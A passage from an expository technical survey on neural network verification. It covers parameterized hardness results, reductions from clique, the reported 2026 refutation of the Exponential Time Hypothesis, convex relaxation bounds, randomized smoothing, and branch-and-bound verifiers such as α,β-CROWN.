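Depth seems to make the problem harder. Barceló and colleagues place minimum change required, again with k as the parameter, in a similar hierarchy whose circuits use majority gates. Deeper networks reach higher levels of this hierarchy, which they take as theoretical support for the common view that shallow networks are easier to interpret than deep ones. The comparison depends on the levels being different, which nobody has proved.

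### Cutting the input space into pieces

Verification does get easier when the number of hidden units, r, is small. Trying every pattern of active and inactive units takes at most 2^r linear programs, so verification is fixed-parameter tractable in r. This approach is feasible for 20 units (about a million linear programs) but not for 1,000.

If the network has few inputs, most of these patterns never occur. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive at a boundary, which is a point for one input, a line for two and a plane for three. With one input, n boundary points create at most n + 1 intervals. With two inputs, n lines cut the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. With d inputs, the number of pieces grows roughly as n^d.

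| Inputs | Most pieces possible with 100 units in one hidden layer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 3 | 166,751 |
| 10 | about 1.9 × 10^13 |
| 100 | 2^100, about 1.3 × 10^30 |

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) extends this to deep networks. Its algorithm starts with the whole input space as one piece and works through the network layer by layer. Within a piece, each next-layer unit's weighted sum is a linear function of the original inputs, so the n units of that layer cut the piece into at most about n^d smaller ones. The algorithm records the inequalities that bound each new piece and the linear function the network computes there, and uses a linear program to discard pieces with no interior.

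If the output counts as a layer, a network with l layers has l − 1 hidden layers and at most about n^((l−1)d) pieces. If linear inequalities describe the perturbation set, a final linear program for each piece finds the highest score on the part of that piece inside the set.

If l and d are both fixed, the method takes polynomial time, but the exponent can be too large for the method to be practical. With five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, the bound on the number of pieces is 50^30, or about 10^51. A given network may have far fewer pieces, but the method has to visit all of them.

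### Why the number of inputs stays in the exponent

A better algorithm would confine d to a separate factor of the running time, as the algorithm for vertex cover does with k. Froese and colleagues prove that no such algorithm exists if FPT ≠ W[1], even for networks with one hidden layer. They study positivity, the problem of deciding whether the output is greater than 0 for at least one input. A yes answer refutes the claim that the output never exceeds 0, so positivity is a verification problem with yes and no swapped.

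Reductions with one input per node, like the one from vertex cover, can't show that the problem is not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs d. An algorithm that took time 2^(2^d) · N^c would be fixed-parameter tractable, but on those networks it would take doubly exponential time in the size of the graph, which is consistent with vertex cover being hard. A reduction from clique must therefore use a number of inputs that depends only on the size of the clique, not on the size of the graph.

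Froese and colleagues start from a version of clique in which each node has one of k colours and the clique must contain one node of each colour. Their network has one real-valued input per colour, and the value of that input selects the node. They give every node its own whole number. For each node with number w, three hidden units compute

ReLU(8(x − w) + 1) − 16 · ReLU(x − w) + ReLU(8(x − w) − 1),

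where x is the input for that node's colour. This function is a narrow spike: it rises from 0 to 1 as x approaches w, falls back to 0, and is 0 everywhere farther than ⅛ from w.

The network must also check that the selected nodes have edges between them. A unit in the only hidden layer receives a single weighted sum of the inputs, so it can't test two inputs separately. The solution is to number the nodes so that no two pairs have the same sum, as with 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21, so the sum of two inputs identifies the pair. For each edge, three more units compute a spike at the sum of its two node numbers, this time with a half-width of ¼.

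Suppose nodes 1 and 2 are red, nodes 4 and 8 are blue, and the edges are 1–8 and 2–4. The edge spikes are at the sums 1 + 8 = 9 and 2 + 4 = 6. At the input (1, 8), both node spikes and one edge spike have height 1, so the total is 3. At (1, 4), the inputs sum to 5, where there is no edge spike, so the total is 2.

With k colours there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the total is at most M = k + k(k − 1)/2. It reaches M if the graph has the required clique. If the total exceeds M − 1, every node term and every edge term must be positive. Each input is then within ⅛ of a node number, so the sum of any two inputs is within ¼ of the sum for those two nodes. The edge term for that pair can be positive only if an edge joins the nodes, so the selected nodes form a clique. Subtracting M − 1 from the total therefore makes the output positive for some input exactly when the clique exists.

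One extra input lets Froese and colleagues remove all the biases. By the same scaling argument as in the 2024 proof for very small balls, the result therefore applies to small perturbation balls as well as to the whole input space. (Zonotope containment, the other problem in the paper's title, is a geometric form of the same question. A zonotope is a solid formed by adding line segments, and the problem is whether one such solid lies inside another.)

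Adding layers raises the hardness class, since positivity for networks with l layers is W[l−1]-hard in d for every l ≥ 2. The proof is simpler with two or more hidden layers. The k inputs specify which k variables of a logical formula are true, the first hidden layer decodes them with spikes, and each later layer computes one level of "and" or "or". For example, ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) turns a sum t of values between 0 and 1 into an "or". The same methods give hardness results for approximating the maximum output and for computing how steeply the output can change.

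### A question that few inputs do make easy

Froese and colleagues contrast positivity with injectivity, the question of whether different inputs always produce different outputs. Deciding injectivity is coNP-complete for a network with one hidden layer. However, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) give an algorithm that runs in about (d + 1)^d times a polynomial in n, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d.

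A single ReLU layer without biases is injective exactly when, at every input, the weight vectors of the active units span all d input dimensions. Inactive units output 0, so if the active units' weight vectors do not span the space, the input can move slightly in some direction without changing any output.

To search for an input where they do not, the algorithm first uses a linear program to look for one at which every unit is inactive. If none exists, Helly's theorem guarantees that some group of at most d + 1 units contains at least one active unit at every input. The algorithm tries each unit in that group. It allows the chosen unit to be active, along with all units whose weight vectors lie in the span of those chosen so far, and repeats the search with the remaining units. Each choice adds a dimension to the span, so a branch ends after at most d choices, and there are at most (d +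 1)^d branches.

This works because each choice uses up some of the d dimensions, just as each choice in the search for a small vertex cover uses up some of the allowed vertices. No comparable limit applies to the search for a positive output, which can depend on small contributions from many units. Froese and colleagues show that with two or more hidden layers, testing injectivity is no longer fixed-parameter tractable in d, under the same kind of assumption.

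### One input, many layers

With one input and one hidden layer of n units, verification requires checking at most n + 1 linear pieces. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth. The function 2 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. Applying it twice gives two such peaks, and each further application doubles the number. A network with 30 hidden layers of two units each can therefore have more than a billion linear pieces on a single input.

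This allows hard problems even on a line, so verification can be NP-complete for deep networks with a single input. Froese and colleagues prove that positivity is also NP-hard for such networks, and that it is W[t]-hard for every t ≥ 1 when the parameter is the number of layers. The brute-force bound n^((l−1)d) is therefore a concern whether the number of inputs d or the number of layers l is fixed, because the other remains in the exponent.

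*Iterated Narrow Networks* shows that verification also stays NP-complete for networks with four inputs and at most four units in every hidden layer, as long as their depth can grow. The paper also studies applying a single network of this width repeatedly to its own output, as in a controller that acts, observes the new state and acts again. Such a network can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

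The simulation stores the machine's tape as real numbers in base 4, using the digit 1 for each 0 on the tape and the digit 3 for each 1. A number that starts with 1 is at most ½ and a number that starts with 3 is at least ¾, so a continuous function can read the first digit. Most points in the box of allowed inputs do not encode a tape. To stop them from causing false answers, one of the four coordinates holds a flag that becomes positive as soon as the network reads an invalid digit, and then stays positive.

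How hard it is to decide whether the system can reach a given region depends on the permitted number of steps, T. If T is written in unary, as T tally marks, the problem is NP-complete. If T is written in digits, a short input can allow exponentially many steps, and the problem is complete for NEXP, the version of NP with exponentially long certificates. With no limit on the steps, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can always give the right answer. This undecidability requires exact arithmetic, because a controller that stores its state in a fixed number of bits has finitely many states, which an algorithm could in principle check.

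### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

If FPT ≠ W[1], the number of inputs d can't be confined to a separate factor f(d) in the running time. But this assumption doesn't rule out a verifier that takes about N^√d steps, which for 100 inputs would mean N^10 steps instead of N^100. To rule out such algorithms, Froese and colleagues relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least about 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables.

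ETH implies a lower bound on the time needed to find cliques, which we can show using the problem of colouring a graph with three colours so that neighbours always differ. We divide the graph's n nodes into k groups and list every valid colouring of each group, at most 3^(n/k) per group. We then build a second graph whose nodes are these partial colourings, with an edge between any two compatible colourings from different groups. A clique of k nodes in the second graph is a valid colouring of the first. An algorithm that found cliques of size k in a graph of N nodes in about N^√k steps would therefore colour the first graph in about 3^(n/√k) steps, which is less than exponential in n if k grows slowly with n. Under ETH, no algorithm colours graphs that fast, so none finds cliques that fast either.

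The same argument rules out a running time of f(k) · N^o(k), where o(k) is any exponent that grows more slowly than k. The reduction to positivity uses only k + 1 inputs, so the bound also applies to networks, and under ETH no verifier runs in time f(d) · N^o(d). Froese and colleagues concluded that enumerating all the pieces is essentially optimal. The latest version of their paper is from 3 September 2026.

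OpenAI and Anthropic published their refutations of ETH on 26 October. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm achieves the new running time, 2^O(n log log n / √log n) times a polynomial, for every fixed clause length, and also counts the satisfying assignments. Because √log n outgrows log log n, the exponent eventually falls below every fixed fraction of n, which ETH ruled out. OpenAI supplied a computer-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Others soon found simpler arguments, including an 18-page elementary proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, which Cook describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

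*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's two methods with the formula (x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃), the same function that the three-input example network computes. Each clause becomes a polynomial that equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. For example, (x₁ or x₂) becomes x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. Multiplying the two polynomials and summing the product over all eight assignments gives the number of satisfying assignments, 5. In a large formula this sum is hard to compute because the clauses share variables.

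We can replace x₂ in the second clause with (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃. At T = 0 the formula is unchanged. At T = 1 the second clause depends only on x₃, so the clauses share no variables and the total is a product of two small counts, 3 × 1. For other values of T the total is 5 − 2T, so the value 3 and the slope −2 at T = 1 are enough to recover the original count of 5 at T = 0. For large formulas, the algorithm makes many such replacements, so that at certain values of T the formula nearly splits into small pieces. It then reconstructs a polynomial from its values and derivatives there. The bound in Fortnow's post comes from OpenAI's other method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network.

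None of this speeds up a computation that anyone could run. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm with the best bound is the same as exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Dias and Lima find a higher threshold for a guaranteed gain. If the number of clauses per variable is bounded, OpenAI's proof guarantees an improvement over trying all 2^n assignments only when the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

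### What the refutation changes for verification

The claim that enumeration is essentially optimal relied on a hypothesis that turned out to be false, but nobody has disproved the claim itself. As Fortnow's post points out, the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true. Disproving the claim would take a much faster verification algorithm, and the new 3-SAT algorithms don't seem to provide one.

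They don't even provide one for clique. Encoding one of n nodes takes about log₂ n bits, so k log₂ n variables are enough to encode k nodes, and an algorithm with a sufficiently small exponent would find the clique in n^o(k) steps. But excluding a pair of nodes that have no edge between them takes a clause with about 2 log₂ n parts, and the new algorithms need clauses of fixed length. Splitting the long clauses into short ones adds new variables for every such pair, usually far too many for the algorithm to save time. Molter describes the same obstacle for a version of clique in which the nodes form a k × k grid and the clique must contain one node from each row.

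Brunner and colleagues mention a separate breakthrough on the clique problem from November 2026. On these grids, it improves only the constant in the exponent of the running time 2^Θ(k log k), where Θ means "proportional to".

Among the proposed replacements for ETH, Brunner and colleagues favour the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It states that no algorithm decides every formula of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε > 0. This rules out an exponent like L^0.99 but allows L divided by a logarithm, so the new algorithms don't contradict it.

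The Satisfiability Hypothesis gives useful bounds in terms of hidden units. Sälzer and Lange's one-hidden-layer network has 2n + m units for a formula with n variables and m clauses. If the hypothesis is true, no algorithm can verify networks with r hidden units in 2^(r^0.99) steps times a polynomial, so trying all 2^r patterns is still close to the best possible. But the hypothesis is too weak to restore the bound in terms of the number of inputs. Exhaustive search for the grid version of clique takes about 2^(k log k) steps, and the hypothesis excludes only running times such as 2^(k^0.99).

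According to Molter, Szeider has therefore proposed assuming that the grid problem is hard. Under this k × k Clique Hypothesis, no algorithm solves the grid problem in 2^o(k log k) steps. The hypothesis implies the old bound for clique, and through the reduction of Froese and colleagues it would restore the bound for verification too. Because it was chosen for these consequences, it is weaker support than ETH seemed to be for the 27 years before ETH turned out to be false.

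| Assumption | Status | Verifiers it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | open | polynomial time on all networks |
| FPT ≠ W[1] | open | f(d) · N^c for d inputs |
| k × k Clique Hypothesis | open | f(d) · N^o(d) for d inputs |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | open | 2^(r^0.99) · N^c for r hidden units |
| ETH | refuted in October 2026 | f(d) · N^o(d) and 2^o(r) · N^c, but the proof no longer works |

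The W-hardness results do not depend on ETH. However, ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], so its refutation has removed one reason to believe that the two classes differ. Molter describes a class M[1], contained in W[1], that differs from FPT if and only if a certain version of ETH holds. That version has also been refuted, so M[1] equals FPT. The main remaining evidence for FPT ≠ W[1] is that nobody has found a fixed-parameter algorithm for clique or for any of the many problems as hard as clique.

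P versus NP is still open too. On 23 November, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The theorem establishes that computing the permanent of a matrix, a sum like the determinant but without minus signs, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that theorists had seen this as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, but it does not imply P ≠ NP. A few days later, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, reported talk of unpublished AI results in an article about what a solution to P versus NP would put at risk. Such rumours are not a reason to revise a theorem that assumes P ≠ NP.

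Two of the results in *Iterated Narrow Networks* hold whether or not P equals NP. The first is that no polynomial-time algorithm can decide what a repeatedly applied network of width 4 will reach within T steps, when T is written as an ordinary number. This follows because NEXP is known to contain problems outside P. The second is that the problem is undecidable without a step limit.

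## Can an approximate answer be had cheaply?

The hardness results so far are about exact answers, and many hard problems become easy once we accept a small error. For neural networks, "approximate" can mean at least three things. An algorithm could compute the distance to the nearest input that flips the network's output to within a guaranteed factor, give a bound that is always safe but may be far too cautious, or give a guarantee for a modified version of the network rather than the original. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a guaranteed factor for all networks. The other two approaches are practical.

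### Distances within a guaranteed factor

Suppose the nearest input with a different label is at distance r₀. A verifier that can't find r₀ might still certify a smaller radius r, and the ratio r₀/r measures how far r falls short. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measure distance as the total absolute change across an input's coordinates. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for networks with n neurons, where o(1) shrinks to 0 as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.

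The proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a list so that together they contain every element. Vertex cover is a special case in which the elements are edges and each set contains the edges that touch one node. For n elements, a greedy method that always takes the set with the most uncovered elements uses at most about ln n times the minimum number of sets. Earlier theorists had shown that no polynomial-time method does noticeably better unless P = NP.

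With Boolean inputs, the translation reuses the vertex-cover network, with one input per set and one hidden unit per element. The smallest number of flips equals the size of the smallest cover, so the same approximation limit applies as for set cover.

Real-valued inputs allow fractional solutions, which made the triangle network easy because raising all three inputs to 5/12 was enough. Weng and colleagues block these solutions by first passing each input u through ReLU(u − 1 + δ) − ReLU(δ − u), where δ is 1 divided by the number of sets. This function rises from −δ at u = 0 to 0 at u = δ, stays at 0 until u = 1 − δ, and reaches δ at u = 1, so a half-raised input gives only 0. For each element, the network takes the highest of these values among the sets containing it, then outputs the lowest result over all elements. The output is positive only if every element has a set whose input exceeds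 1 − δ. For the triangle, δ is ⅓, so two inputs must exceed ⅔, and the smallest possible total is just over 4/3.

In this proof n counts the elements, and the gadgets, maxima and minima need further units. Measured by all hidden units, the factor is therefore a smaller constant times the logarithm. (Weng and colleagues also proved a running-time bound on the assumption that ETH is true. Since ETH is false, their proof no longer establishes that bound.)

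For general networks, even those with one hidden layer, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the distance to within any fixed factor, or even a logarithmic one, unless P = NP. The clique network of Froese and colleagues has a positive output somewhere exactly when a graph has the required clique. Suppose we add one more input z to this network, and add ReLU(z − D) to its output. If the clique exists, the output is positive where the original inputs equal the numbers of the clique's nodes, at a moderate distance from the origin. If it doesn't, the output can be positive only if z exceeds D. Since a thousand-digit D adds only about a thousand digits to the network's description, the distances in the two cases can differ enormously. An algorithm that guaranteed the distance to within a factor of a million would therefore decide whether the clique exists, and a large enough D gives the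 same result for any other fixed factor.

### The highest output and the steepest slope

The maximum output is no easier to approximate than the distance. Froese and colleagues show that estimating the maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard for networks with one or more hidden layers, and for deep networks even with a single input. This is because such an estimate must have the same sign as the maximum, and deciding whether the maximum is positive is already hard.

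This argument depends on where zero is, because adding a constant to the output changes what counts as a factor of two. Soltanalian's networks from the proof about random noise avoid this problem. Without the noise, the maximum for an unsatisfiable formula of the kind used there is at most 90% of the maximum for a satisfiable one of the same length, so even estimating the maximum to within 5% is NP-hard.

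Another way to get a safe radius is to use the Lipschitz constant L, the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. If the score at x is s > 0, the label cannot change within distance s/L. For a ReLU network, L is the slope of the steepest linear piece.

Computing L exactly is NP-hard for networks with one or more hidden layers. Froese and colleagues prove this by adding to the clique network an input y that shifts all the other inputs together. Let T be the highest possible total of the node and edge spikes. Near a clique, increasing y can raise all of these spikes at once, and the slope reaches 8T². If there is no clique, at least one of the T spikes needed is missing, so L is at most 8T² − 8. For a clique of two nodes, T = 3 and these values are 72 and 64.

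These values are close together, so this proof doesn't rule out a rough estimate of L. Froese and colleagues rule that out too for networks with two hidden layers. They pass the output of the clique network through one more ReLU, so that the new output is always 0 if there is no clique. L is then 0 if there is no clique and positive if there is one, so an estimate of L within any multiplicative factor would distinguish the two cases.

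The problem becomes tractable for input-convex networks, in which all weights after the first layer are non-negative, so the output is a convex function of the input. The slopes of such a network form the projection of a region defined by polynomially many linear inequalities. If distance is the total movement of the inputs, L is the largest slope along any single input, which can be found by solving 2d linear programs, where d is the number of inputs. If every input may move by up to ε independently, L is the largest sum of absolute slopes. Finding it takes 2^d linear programs, which is feasible only for small d.

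### Interval bounds and the triangle relaxation

Most practical methods make no promise about the factor. They compute a range that certainly contains every output, and the range may be too wide. A small example with one input shows where the excess comes from:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − ½), with x between −1 and 1.

The function f is 0 up to x = 0, rises to ½ at x = ½, and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Suppose we want to certify the true claim that f never exceeds 0.6.

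Interval bounds track only the lowest and highest value of each unit. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and ½, so f is at most 1 − 2 · 0 = 1. This bound combines values that never occur together, since the first unit reaches 1 only at x = 1, where the second is ½.

The triangle relaxation keeps some of each unit's dependence on x. If the weighted sum z of a unit ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the relaxation replaces h = ReLU(z) with three inequalities: h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). On a graph of h against z, they enclose the smallest triangle that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. For the first unit, the third inequality is h₁ ≤ ½(x + 1). The upper bound on f is therefore the maximum of ½(x + 1) − 2 · max(0, x − ½), which is ¾ at x = ½.

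| Method | Range for f | Certifies f ≤ 0.6? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 to ½ | yes |
| Triangle relaxation | −½ to ¾ | no |
| Intervals | −1 to 1 | no |

Neither method can certify the property, and neither gives a wrong answer. (If we treat x below 0 and x above 0 as separate cases, the triangle bound becomes exact here, and complete verifiers rely on such case splits.)

The excess can build up with depth, because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* gives an example of a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each. The network's true output range is −33 to 18.89, but the interval bounds are −56 and 32.

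With the triangle relaxation, bounding the output requires solving a linear program, which is slow for large networks. Fast-Lin, one of the two algorithms that Weng and colleagues introduce alongside their hardness theorem, replaces the two lower sides of the triangle with one line parallel to the upper side. The bounds can then be computed with matrix products alone. For f, the result happens to be the same, ¾.

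On small networks, the radii certified by Weng and colleagues' algorithms were within a factor of 2 to 3 of the exact distance that Reluplex found, and the computation was more than 10,000 times faster. The bounds were therefore of some use there, even without a guaranteed approximation factor. On larger networks, the exact distance is unknown. For three CIFAR image classifiers with 5 to 7 layers, Fast-Lin's radii were 14 to 21 times smaller than the successful changes found by an attack when each input could change independently. Some of that gap may exist because the attack does not necessarily find the smallest change that alters the classification.

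### The convex relaxation barrier

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, but faster methods such as Fast-Lin only approximate it. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested whether solving the full relaxation would remove most of the looseness. They solved linear programs for the lowest and highest value of every hidden unit, then for the output, using a cluster of 1,000 nodes and more than 22 years of processor time.

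The robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies after some change of at most ε per pixel. The share of images on which an attack succeeds is a lower bound on it, and the share that cannot be certified as robust is an upper bound. The table shows the robust error on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. The exact solver had a one-hour time limit, so some of its entries are ranges.

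| Training | ε | Attack: error at least | Exact solver | Full triangle relaxation: error at most | Fast version: error at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| With a relaxation | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the normally trained network, solving the relaxation fully lowered the error bound by 10 percentage points but left it at least 17 points above the true error. Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They also proved that a second family of methods, based on dual optimisation problems, cannot give a tighter bound. In another experiment, on ten digit images, the certified radii for networks trained normally or on attacked images were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the radii at which attacks succeeded.

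The last row of the table is much better because the training procedure used a relaxation, which tends to produce networks that relaxations can analyse well. A tighter relaxation is not necessarily better for training, however. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, note that the best certified training methods of the time all used interval bounds, the loosest kind. Tighter relaxations lead to harder optimisation problems, but training with intervals reduces ordinary accuracy.

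### Same function, different network

How loose a bound is depends on the network as well as on the function it computes. On the interval from −1 to 1, the example function can also be written as

f(x) = ReLU(½ − ReLU(x − ½) − ReLU(½ − x)).

The inner units are never negative, so the expression inside the outer ReLU is at most ½, and the outer ReLU turns negative values into 0. Plain interval bounds now give an output range of exactly 0 to ½, which certifies the property.

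This raises the question of whether every function can be computed by some network on which a given relaxation is exact. Baader and colleagues require the bounds to be exact on every box of inputs. They find such networks for all increasing or decreasing piecewise linear functions of one input, using interval bounds. With the triangle relaxation, such networks also exist for all convex piecewise linear functions of one input. With multi-neuron relaxations, which bound several units of a layer jointly, they exist for every piecewise linear function of one input.

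The triangle relaxation already fails to give exact bounds for the maximum of two inputs. When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, it gives the obvious network, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no ReLU network for this function gets exact bounds from the relaxation on every box of inputs. This is odd because the function never decreases when an input rises, so evaluating it at (1, 1) gives its exact maximum.

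However, exactness is a strict standard. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any chosen error, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are within that error of the function's true bounds. Such a network may be large and hard to construct, so the theorem is little help to someone who has already trained a different network.

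Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that multi-neuron relaxations cannot in general remove the barrier for a given network, even if each layer's relaxation is the tightest convex one possible. Such relaxations do remove it for the maximum of two numbers, where treating the units jointly gives the exact bound of 1.

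Their counterexample has two inputs between −1 and 1. Its first ReLU layer outputs pairs (u₁, u₂) that fill a small triangle at the origin and two line segments along the axes, ending at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 on all these pairs. A convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain their midpoint (1, 1), where the value is 0. Any method that passes only a convex set to the next layer therefore gives a lower bound of 0 or less. Scaling up the last layer makes the error arbitrarily large.

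Analysing several layers jointly doesn't solve the problem either. Whatever fixed fraction of the layers is analysed together, short of all of them, Mao and colleagues can separate the two halves of the counterexample by inserting enough layers that merely copy their input. A polynomial-time relaxation that was always exact would prove P = NP, but this result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP, because it also covers relaxations with unlimited computing time for each layer.

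Rewriting the network can make the bounds exact, as it did for f. Mao and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent network for which the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation gives exact bounds. But their construction adds final layers that clip the output to its true range, so one must already know that range to build the network.

### Randomized smoothing

When a network is difficult to analyse, engineers can instead build a new classifier from it by randomized smoothing. To classify an input x, this classifier adds random noise to x many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes a majority vote. The noise is usually Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ for every feature.

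Suppose the network gives the winning label to noisy copies of x with probability p > ½. Then the smoothed classifier keeps that label at every point within Euclidean distance

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved this guarantee in 2019. With σ = 0.25, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.32, and 0.99 gives 0.58. If there are more than two labels and the runner-up has probability at most q, the radius is (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

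The formula comes from the worst case. Among all regions that contain a noisy copy of x with probability p, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) loses probability fastest as x moves. Its boundary is at distance σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x, and the vote is tied when x reaches it. For any other region with the same p, x must move at least that far to tie the vote.

This argument uses nothing about the network except p, so the network's size and depth don't matter. The hardness proofs don't apply to the vote because they concern the original network, which may still have a flip right next to x. If the flip is confined to a narrow spike, like those in the clique network, few noisy copies land there, so the vote barely changes.

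Computing p exactly would be a hard counting problem, but sampling gives a good lower bound. If all n noisy copies get the same label, then p is at least α^(1/n) with confidence 1 − α. For 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, this bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ, the largest that this many samples can certify. Each input takes 100,000 runs of the network, and ten times as many would raise the radius only to 4.35σ. A larger σ helps more, but the network then has to recognise noisier images and makes more mistakes.

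High dimension causes a more serious problem when each pixel can change by up to ε. The corner of that box is at Euclidean distance ε√d from the centre, so a radius of R covers only ε = R/√d. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so √d is about 388. Certifying ε = 8/255, a common benchmark, therefore requires a radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples, σ would have to be at least 3.2, about three times the range from black to white, and no image would be recognisable. No formula that uses only p can fix this for Gaussian noise, because the worst-case half-space may face a corner of the box.

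*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis* keeps the original network and runs it on random inputs from the perturbation set to estimate the range of each hidden unit. It then computes linear bounds from these narrower ranges. On MNIST and CIFAR networks, the paper reports values of ε, with at least 99% confidence, that are up to 2.26 times those of randomized smoothing and up to 3.62 times those of worst-case bounds.

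Random sampling can miss the inputs with the lowest scores. If we draw 459 random inputs, we can be 99% confident that at most 1% of the perturbation set scores below the lowest score in the sample. But an attacker can search that 1%, and the lowest scores may occupy a far smaller region. The method therefore also uses extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, to estimate how far the true minimum could lie below the sampled one.

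## How far do working verifiers reach, and are trained networks easier than the worst case?

When a relaxation fails to certify a property, the property may still be true. Complete verifiers settle such questions by branch and bound, which divides the problem into cases and computes new bounds for each one. This takes exponential time in the worst case, but the best tool in the 2026 verification competition answered 94% of the questions in the main track, most of them with time limits of a few minutes or less.

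### Bound, split, repeat

To prove that a network's score stays below a threshold, a verifier first uses a relaxation to compute an upper bound on the score. If the bound is below the threshold, the proof is complete. Otherwise the verifier chooses a ReLU whose weighted sum z can be positive or negative, and considers the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 separately. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it no longer needs a relaxation. The verifier computes a new bound for each case and splits again wherever the bound is still too high. It also tests individual inputs, because a single input that violates the property disproves it. Once a case fixes the sign of every ReLU's weighted sum, a linear program gives the exact maximum for that case, so the search always ends.

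The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − ½) never exceeds ½ for x between −1 and 1, but the triangle relaxation gave an upper bound of ¾, too high to certify that f ≤ 0.6. Splitting on ReLU(x) solves this:

- If x ≤ 0, ReLU(x) is 0. Since x − ½ is then negative, ReLU(x − ½) is 0 too, and the maximum of f is 0.
- If x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) is exactly x. The relaxation of the other unit gives f ≤ x − 2 · max(0, x − ½), which is highest at x = ½, where it equals ½.

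Both maxima are below 0.6, so one split is enough. For x ≤ 0, the split also fixed the sign of the other unit, and large searches depend on splits that fix the signs of other units in this way.

Looser bounds take less computation but need more cases. Interval bounds can't certify f ≤ 0.6 after the same split, because for x ≥ 0 they allow f to reach 1. If the verifier repeatedly halves the range of x instead, interval bounds succeed once the range is divided into six pieces, the smallest 1/16 wide. Halving input ranges works well for networks with a handful of inputs, but for images with thousands of inputs, verifiers usually split on ReLUs.

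Each split replaces one case with two. If the bounds settle none of the new cases, d rounds of splitting produce 2^d cases. A network with 300 ReLUs whose signs are undecided could require 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

The most successful verifier, α,β-CROWN, is designed to handle each case with little computation. For every undecided unit, it replaces the two lower sides of the triangle with a single line, h ≥ αz, and searches for the slopes α between 0 and 1 that give the tightest bound. For f on the whole range, a slope of 0 for the unit ReLU(x − ½) gives an upper bound of 1, a slope of 1 gives 3, and a slope of ¼ gives ¾, the same bound as the full triangle. After the split, for x ≥ 0, the best slope is ½ and the bound is ½.

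A second set of numbers, β, accounts for the splits. In a case where z ≥ 0, the verifier may add βz to an upper bound for any β ≥ 0. This never lowers the bound at inputs in the case, so the bound remains valid there. It does lower the bound at inputs outside the case, but those no longer matter. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that this avoids solving a linear program for each case, and that a graphics processor (GPU) can bound thousands of cases at once by multiplying matrices.

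### From days to seconds on the aircraft networks

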